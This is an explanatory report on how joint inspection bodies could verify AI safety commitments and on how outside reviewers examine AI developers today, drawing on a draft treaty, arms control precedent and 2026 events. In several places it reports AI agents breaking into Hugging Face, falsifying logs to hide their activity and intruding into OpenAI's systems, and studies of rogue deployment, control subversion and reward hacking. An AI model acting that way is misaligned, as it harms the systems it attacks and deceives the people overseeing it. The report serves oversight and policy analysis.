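# Joint inspection and review bodies for AI safety commitments: reporting, blocking and acting on findings

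## What a joint inspection body is and what it would check

A joint inspection body is an institution through which two or more governments, sometimes with other outside parties, check together whether each government is keeping an agreed rule. Arms control has relied on such bodies for decades, mainly for nuclear and chemical weapons. No treaty has yet created one for artificial intelligence, though researchers have drafted agreements that would. The rules would govern developers, the companies and laboratories that train advanced AI models. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI risk.

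### From suspicion to remedy

Suppose two rival states have promised each other to declare every large training run (the computation that produces a new model) before it starts. Inspectors from both states suspect that a developer in one of them ran undeclared training, because the developer's data centre used more power in the spring than the declared work explains.

The inspection is the site visit, when inspectors count chips, compare power and network logs with the work the operator declared, and question staff. A finding states what they observed and how sure they are of it. Here the finding might be that power use over nineteen days fits training better than it fits answering users' queries, and that the logs for six of those days are missing. A report gives the finding to whoever has a right to see it and may recommend what to do. Someone then makes the compliance determination, which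 is the decision on whether the facts breach the commitment. The last step is a remedy, a measure that corrects or answers the violation, from added monitoring to sanctions.

The finding about power use is a matter of engineering, so competent engineers from either state should be able to agree on it. The determination depends on how one reads the agreement, including whether the run was large enough to count, whether an exemption covered it, and how much the missing logs should weigh against the developer. Governments tend to keep that decision for themselves. The process can also stall at any point. Inspectors may get in and learn little, or they may confidently report a finding to a council whose members cannot agree on what it means.

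*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025; "the draft agreement" from here on) is a full treaty of this kind, written in November 2025 by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation. It aims to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until developers can do so safely, which the team thinks could take decades. The treaty would create two bodies. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its only initial members, would set policy and approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of sites where someone suspects a violation. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would do the technical work, with divisions for tracking chips, verifying how owners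 use them, policing research and gathering information. The team concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not exist and calls its numerical limits guesses. It also cautions that arms control precedents show that states can adopt a mechanism but do not establish whether it would work for AI.

### Who inspects, and who decides

In party-on-party inspection, each government sends its own officials to inspect the other's sites. The United States and the Soviet Union did this under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 and the START treaty of 1991. For thirteen years, the 1987 treaty let inspectors watch the perimeter and gates of former missile plants, but not enter the plants. They could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to hold a relevant missile. This kind of inspection is attractive because a government readily believes its own officials,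 but the two sides can report different findings, and there is no neutral staff to settle the disagreement.

A treaty can instead create its own inspectorate. The Chemical Weapons Convention set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose staff answer to the organisation and apply the same procedures to every member. A new inspectorate has to recruit and train its staff from scratch.

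Assigning inspections to an existing organisation can save time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) got its statute in 1956, fourteen years before the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons came into force, and the treaty gave the agency's inspectors a new job. Each country agreed the details of its inspections separately with the agency. The IAEA now monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and some 23,000 seals. It is hard to name an international organisation with comparable experience of data centres, so this approach would probably save less time for AI than it did for nuclear inspections.

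The draft agreement mixes the first two models. A medium-sized training run needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors present at the facility, and either country's inspectors can withhold it. The Coalition Technical Body's own staff get supervised access to the training data and may monitor the run in progress.

Whichever model supplies the inspectors, they are hired for their expertise and are subordinate to a political body. Scher and colleagues based their Executive Council on the IAEA's Board of Governors, which is made up of member states. In a dispute, the Council may ask the technical body to compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. Only the Council, whose members are appointed to represent governments, determines that a violation took place, and any member can block that decision.

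### What inspectors could observe

Some AI safety commitments leave much more evidence than others. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese, American and other researchers, treats turning broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims" as a separate task and says that the mechanisms for checking vary in maturity.

A limit on computing power is the easiest commitment to check. The usual unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one arithmetic step on a chip. The draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. States must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and provide the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) must be kept in a declared facility open to inspectors.

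The sixteen-chip line follows from how long a cluster of that size would take to reach the compute thresholds. Sixteen H100s working at half their rated speed, in a number format that favours fast training, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. An undeclared cluster of that size could therefore reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴.

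Large sites are also hard to hide because of their size and power use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000, and expect real difficulty with those below 100. Inside a declared site, the speed of the connections between chips gives inspectors another clue to whether the site is used for training, since training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model does.

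However, a fixed compute limit would allow more capable models as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms divide the computation needed for a given level of ability by three every year. If that continued, after two years a run of about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today, and after four years about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP would be enough. Inspectors could still measure computation accurately, but the same measurement would correspond to an increasingly capable model.

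When a developer must test a model before release, inspectors can easily establish that a test took place and when. It is harder to establish that the testers tried seriously to draw out dangerous abilities, and that the model they tested is the one the developer released. The draft agreement partly addresses this by letting the technical body's officials run evaluations themselves, at its own facilities or at monitored sites, and give governments a summary. But a test comes after training, and nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. For this reason, Scher and colleagues settled on limiting computation, though they would have preferred to limit capabilities directly.

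To check a security standard, inspectors can examine locks, access lists and network settings, and try to break in. A pass shows only that the developer met the standard on the day of the visit. Much of the rest of their evidence would come from logs, which can be falsified. In 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to the US broadcaster VOA, citing Reuters. Inspectors who rely on a developer's records would need some assurance that neither the staff nor the software had altered them.

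A ban on a kind of research is the hardest of these commitments to check, because the prohibited activity may consist of a few people thinking and running small experiments. The draft agreement proposes interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work, and embedding American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough, they think, for states to follow a significant fraction of them. As an indirect check, approved medium-sized runs could use only techniques from a published list, so an unfamiliar method in the code would be a sign of prohibited research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures would do little to detect a small group working on some other approach to AI with ordinary computers.

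### Whose violation it is

Treaties bind states, but private companies do most of the training. The draft agreement therefore has each state promise not to conduct a prohibited run itself and "not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct one. This makes the state the inspected party even when a company owns the data centre, and a company's secret run can put its government in breach.

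National law has to extend a treaty's duties to companies. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1998 implementation act and Commerce Department regulations bound American firms to the treaty's rules. The draft agreement would similarly have each state empower an agency to penalise banned research. Large data centres could stay in private hands under monitoring. This arrangement has domestic precedents, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of stationing two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

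The government may have ordered the undeclared run, known of it and done nothing, or learned of it from the inspectors. A rival would react very differently to each, but the evidence that would distinguish them is probably in ministries and private conversations, which data-centre inspectors do not see. The draft agreement requires a state that discovers an illegal run to halt and report it, which gives an honest government a way to show good faith. Responsibility is even harder to assign when work crosses borders. A company in one country may employ an engineer in a second who operates chips in a third, so Scher and colleagues drafted their research ban to make each state responsible for its own part.

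Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, but its political status makes it an awkward signatory. It is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, yet the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under an agreement between the IAEA, Taiwan and the United States. One proposal is to use a similar arrangement for AI.

Companies' promises to their own government work differently. The White House accord of September 2026, for example, gives no foreign government a right to inspect anything. Six American firms have since agreed under the accord to hire an outside auditor by the end of December, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's account of a White House statement.

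### What the United States and China have agreed so far

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the U.S. and Chinese governments had held a first AI dialogue by 24 September 2026. The following night, the White House published the results of that week's summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. They included a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet by November, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what kind of notice each side would give.

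US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed the plan for direct alerts in a speech in New York on 10 November. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice in evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list pre-release testing among the topics. It also found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert.

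Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry spoke more generally of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, and mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The day after the meeting, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gives no further details on their content or timing.

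Nothing in these published accounts provides for inspection. A government writes an incident alert about events on its own territory, when it chooses to, and the recipient gains no right to inspect. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that before alerts could work, each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Inspectors would need much the same groundwork, so a working alert channel could be a step towards a joint body. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is less hopeful. He thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two governments will allow.

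The next occasion is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Reuters expected a fourth Trump-Xi meeting of the year. Britain takes over the G20 presidency there, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants an AI safety pact ready for the following summit, in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, predicts that he will avoid any substantive move in Miami and open private talks instead.

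## How outside reviewers examine AI developers today

No joint body inspects AI developers yet, but outsiders do examine them. Government institutes test some models before release, and rival companies have tested each other's. Since the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI have also begun to let independent researchers work inside their companies. The developer's consent mostly determines who gets access, who can edit or withhold the report, who has to act on it, and what happens if nobody does. European law is the main exception.

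### Tests by national institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, held its first joint exercise in November 2024. American, British and Singaporean specialists led the tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which covered academic knowledge, accuracy about texts the testers supplied, and performance in several languages. Meta had already published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so the institutes could run it without Meta's permission. In a second exercise, which covered ten languages, automated graders and human annotators sometimes disagreed about whether an answer was acceptable. The institutes ran the exercises to improve testing methods, and Meta had no duty to act on the results.

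Most leading American developers keep the weights of their best models secret, so institutes can test those models only with the developer's agreement. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies on safety, that it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the candidates for launch. It said it had worked with the American and British institutes and with private groups, including METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI reports on testers' findings "where possible and relevant" in the document it publishes with each model, and it decides what that document includes.

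Testers may also see something different from what users get. The UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had only OpenAI's assurance that they worked. Developers also have no obligation to follow the institute's advice, so OpenAI would not have had to act on a bad result.

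The US government also relies on cooperation. In June 2026, President Trump used an executive order to ask developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) treats this voluntary framework as continuing the testing promises the Biden White House obtained from developers in 2023.

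### Reviews by rivals and non-profits

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. It resembled party-on-party inspection, but between companies instead of governments. A rival's staff know how to test a model and where problems are likely to be. They also have a commercial interest in finding faults, but may have some reason to be lenient while their own models are under review. Neither company had to change anything as a result.

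METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, ran a wider exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. It wanted to find out whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and supplied unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report on all four.

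No company had the right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But before approving the release of its information, a company could leave the exercise without METR announcing it, so a fifth company could have started and withdrawn without readers learning of it. Companies could also remove or anonymise unpublished information about themselves. METR flagged these cuts only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

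METR also chose to leave out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It attributes these choices partly to its need for good working relationships with developers. It still published its conclusion that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not highly robust ones.

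In earlier work, METR had let the developer review the text. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR cut from its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to the company. He said the cuts had not affected the conclusions or the tone, and he thought developer review was reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

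### The Hugging Face investigation

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, from the research group Redwood Research, joined them on contract. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), includes their terms of access as well as their findings.

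OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. When the team questioned how the company had assembled its data, OpenAI invited them back for two more days. It invited them back again when their second report noted that the data were incomplete. On the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used their main message board for coordination.

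To test how complete this larger collection was, the team took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Without the third visit, they would have had less than a quarter as many transcripts, and OpenAI would have chosen all of them because they showed signs of intrusion.

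OpenAI also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. The agreed scope left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI had already deactivated the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, so the team could not run new experiments on it.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. To protect its intellectual property, it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. The team paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI had agreed at the outset that the team could describe the general scope and terms of their work. The team states on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts noted in the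 text. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

Wijk and colleagues also describe a pressure that did not come from a contract. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and this influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They still stand by their conclusions. Disclosing this influence helps readers judge the report, though readers cannot tell which sentences it changed.

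OpenAI had no duty to act on the findings. It published its own account of the incident, which the team neither saw beforehand nor verified. The Decoder reports that METR has called for systematic investigations of the worst incidents, led or reviewed by independent researchers with broad access to models and training data.

The state of California also sued OpenAI in November, and a court can impose consequences that the outside researchers could not. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

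### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months, ideally with much the same access as an employee. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit such evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access".

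On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that reviewers it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports, but would remove confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major cuts.

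Anthropic was the first AI developer to give outside reviewers internal access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it had started giving a METR team employee-like access by 15 October, and METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and with the consultancy Accenture.

Accenture has closer business ties to Anthropic, the company it is supposed to assess. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is discussing trials with non-profits that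 would use their own money.

OpenAI announced its first arrangements on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, and their terms differ:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their task as finding out whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether training encourages it.
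- Transluce will spend six weeks on site. It will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what its designers intended), according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It will set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) noted.
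- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

Access to staff has been the most disputed part. Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be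 enough* (2026).

Employees may be cautious even when the rules allow them to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

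Under Apollo's unusually specific publication terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell its evaluators only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for a week. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and the logs were inconclusive, Apollo could not publish the claim. It could tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions, but readers would not learn what the claim was.

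The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has followed the pledges closely, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but concluded in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the terms fall short of Altman's September promise. That seems right on the published details, since an employee would not normally need the company's permission to discuss work with a colleague.

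### Whether developers have a veto

Developers give several reasons for wanting control. Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. According to Reuters' sources, the companies also worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. The companies have discussed having their own employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

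The security concern has some basis. METR disclosed in a list of its recent work that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator with deep access to several developers would be an even more attractive target.

Reviewers sometimes need the same information that a developer wants to protect. Details of how the developer rewarded a model during training may be valuable to competitors, and they may also explain why the model cheats. A rule that lets the developer withhold trade secrets therefore gives it some power over safety findings, even if it uses the rule in good faith.

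Developers have close to a full veto over outside reviewers' access. They can decline a review, choose the reviewer, narrow the dates or leave out a model. The main exception is models with published weights. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* records that in June 2025 METR evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without either company's involvement. Reviewers working only from the weights would still not see a developer's training data, internal messages or security.

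Developers have less power over publication, and how much they have varies by contract. They can usually remove facts from a report, but under the better agreements they cannot suppress its conclusions, and reviewers can say that cuts affected the report. Reviewers have published critical findings. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found several new vulnerabilities.

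That record does not show how much developers hold back, because reviews that never took place produce no reports. Reviewers also depend on the company to invite them back, which may influence what they write even when it asks for no cuts. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

None of the published terms described here requires a company to delay a release, fix a fault or even respond to a finding, so under these terms a developer can ignore a report even if it has no veto over the text. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

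### Audit pledges and binding rules

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary, one-page pledge, although Trump has called it "morally binding". Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the text does not specify how evaluators should conduct their reviews, who would pay for the reviews or how evaluators would report. OpenAI presents its November arrangements as part of its commitments under the accord. A company that signed and then ignored its auditor would face embarrassment and perhaps political pressure, but no penalty under the accord.

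California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The largest developers must publish the safety framework they follow and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design and disclose their own safety practices because they hold much of the technical expertise, and gives government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. Developers must say how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require them to hire one.

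SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in other states, including New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315. Two other California bills from 2025 dealt with the assessors. SB 813 proposed that state-approved private organisations certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. Measures like these would give the state some say over who is qualified to assess developers, which companies now decide for themselves.

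The European Commission has much stronger powers under the EU's AI Act. Providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through the provider's software interface, or access to the source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning those serious enough to affect the EU as a whole.

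If the Commission finds a problem, it can ask the provider to comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can decline an evaluation by METR or the British institute, but refusing the Commission access for an evaluation is itself grounds for a fine. A developer with €20 billion in turnover would risk a fine of up to €600 million for refusing, which it could challenge before the EU's Court of Justice.

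The European Commission acts on behalf of 27 governments, which makes it the closest existing institution to a joint body with powers over developers. But it enforces EU law against companies and does not check whether the United States and China are keeping promises to each other.

| Arrangement | Who gets access | Who may edit or withhold the report | Who must act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
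| International network's joint exercises | Institutes, using published weights | The institutes | Nobody | No penalty |
| US and UK testing before release | Institutes, by agreement with the developer | The developer controls its own account of the results | Nobody | No penalty |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Each company's testers | Each company controls its own account | Nobody | No penalty |
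| METR's four-company review, 2026 | METR, with company consent | Companies can remove their non-public information or leave silently | Nobody | No penalty |
| Hugging Face investigation | Three researchers, within OpenAI's scope | OpenAI can remove non-public information | Nobody | No penalty from the review; California has sued separately |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Known evaluators control publication; Anthropic can approve new firms' reports | No published duty | No published penalty |
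| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Four groups, on different terms | OpenAI can request or make confidentiality cuts; Apollo can describe their effect | No published duty | No published penalty |
| White House accord | Auditors whom the companies choose | No rule | Signatories, voluntarily | No legal penalty |
| California's SB 53 | State bodies receive disclosures and incident reports | The developer writes its own disclosures | The developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
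| EU AI Act | The Commission and experts it appoints | The Commission controls its own evaluation | The provider, when the Commission requires measures | Fines; restriction or withdrawal of the model |

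## How inspectors reach a finding and report it

Most outside reviewers of AI developers work on terms the developer has accepted. Inspectors under a treaty would report to governments that distrust each other and would judge a finding partly by who made it.

### Who does the inspecting

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of arms control agreements. Two short analyses of it came out of a research sprint on AI governance in April 2026. The data cover 99 mechanisms for checking compliance that treaties created between 1959 and 2015. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) counts 31 agreements, while *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) counts 33. Neither paper explains the difference, but their figures on inspectors match.

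When only two countries sign a treaty, they almost always inspect each other. Their own officials run 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms (95%). Among the 38 mechanisms in treaties with more members, the parties inspect each other in 53%, bodies created by the treaties handle 26%, and existing outside organisations handle 21%. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give a practical reason for the difference. Two governments can arrange visits to each other, but a treaty with 100 members has 4,950 possible pairs.

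Institutions handle 9 of the 13 challenge inspection mechanisms in the database, but only 21 of the 99 mechanisms overall. Chennery and colleagues conclude that an institution's credibility matters most when relations are hostile. That may be right, but the sample is small, and large treaties tend to have both a permanent staff and a challenge procedure, so the data cannot show that one led to the other. The database also counts the mechanisms that treaties provide for, not how often they are used. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that governments have historically not used formal challenge inspections when a great power was protecting the suspected violator.

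The type of inspector also affects what inspectors may see. Institutional inspectors tend to get access to wider areas, while officials inspecting a rival concentrate on particular items. Institutions use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as parties inspecting each other. Promises not to interfere with national technical means (a state's own satellites and other remote collection) appear ten times, only in bilateral treaties. The draft agreement would be unusual because it contains such a promise but is open to every country.

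The two teams draw different lessons for AI. Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral arrangements in which governments oversee laboratories, and prepare an international inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new inspectorate organised like the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It would rely mainly on continuous monitoring for information, with site visits as a backup. The record favours having the United States and China inspect each other on routine visits under a first agreement, and gives some support to using neutral inspectors for challenge inspections.

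To keep challenge teams neutral, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* bars nationals of the accusing and inspected countries from joining them. The OPCW's Director-General picks each team from a list of specially designated inspectors. The draft agreement has no such exclusion and requires both countries to approve the team, which gives the inspected party some influence over who reports on it. However, a strict ban on nationals would probably exclude most people who have worked on the largest AI training runs.

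Pay is another obstacle. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI developers may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it limits their service to seven years. It is not yet clear which Chinese agency would supply inspectors. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight government and military bodies with an interest in the subject and finds that none has clear authority to evaluate frontier AI risks.

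### What inspectors would examine

Inspectors can learn about a data centre from chip counts and power records, but they would need to see inside the company to learn what a developer is working on. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026, in the online publication AI Frontiers) proposes Whole-Lab Inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work on site at each country's leading AI companies. They would also have read-only access to code, work logs, internal messages and data on how the company uses its chips. According to the article, they would see as much as a company's chief information security officer but could not operate anything.

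Much of the equipment for this already exists. According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes, and all of them log experiments to track computing time. An inspector could begin with the jobs that use the most computation, read the code and messages about each one, and question the person who submitted it. At the data centre with unexplained power use, this would show which jobs ran during the nineteen days and who started them, which power readings alone could not show.

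This access would also let governments agree on more specific rules than a limit on computation. Inspectors could check how long AI agents work without supervision, or whether a company is using them to design their successors. They could also measure how much a model improves during post-training (training after the initial run) and see which abilities the training data is meant to develop.

To handle the volume of records, Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors direct AI agents to search them for possible violations. These could be the company's own agents or outside ones that the inspectors trust. The company's own agents seem a poor choice, since the company would control the tool that selects what inspectors read. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify logs during the Hugging Face attack, which is another reason to have people check a random sample by hand.

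Even with complete access to a company, inspectors learn only what happens there. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists an "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the main difficulties of checking AI agreements. One authentic log can be enough to show that a prohibited run took place, but inspectors cannot use logs to rule out such runs everywhere. To reduce this problem, Choussat and Khoja propose obtaining production and sales records from the few companies that make advanced chips and comparing the total with the number of chips that inspectors have seen.

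### The secrecy objection

A government may refuse inspection because inspectors from a rival state would learn trade secrets. Many people who doubt that a slowdown is workable think states would accept inspection only with technology that protects these secrets, and that this technology is years away.

Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets are already poorly protected. Employees move between companies, publish research and describe breakthroughs on internal message boards. A foreign state can bribe or coerce staff, break into networks or tamper with hardware before delivery. They conclude that inspection would reveal little that a determined state could not steal.

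This reply only partly answers the objection. A thief usually gets fragments, cannot ask the engineers what they mean, and may lose access at any time, whereas an inspector would get the complete, current version and someone to explain it. Inspectors would also learn how the company detects intruders, which would help anyone planning to break in later. Whichever country was ahead would lose more. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own draft agreement risks leaking sensitive information and gives up the American lead.

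Some information is less sensitive, such as industry-level measures of how computation and data affect ability. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that most leading developers in both countries probably know these measures, so sharing them would not change the balance between the two. That argument does not extend to a company's code or unreleased methods, which Whole-Lab Inspection would open to a rival's officials.

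The draft agreement bars inspectors from removing storage devices or data from a facility where a monitored training run takes place. They will still remember what they read, and a good engineer can take away an idea without notes. Whole-Lab Inspection therefore seems realistic only if each government comes to fear the other's unsupervised AI work more than the loss of its own secrets. Choussat and Khoja expect a political shock to bring that about.

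### Checks that need less trust in people

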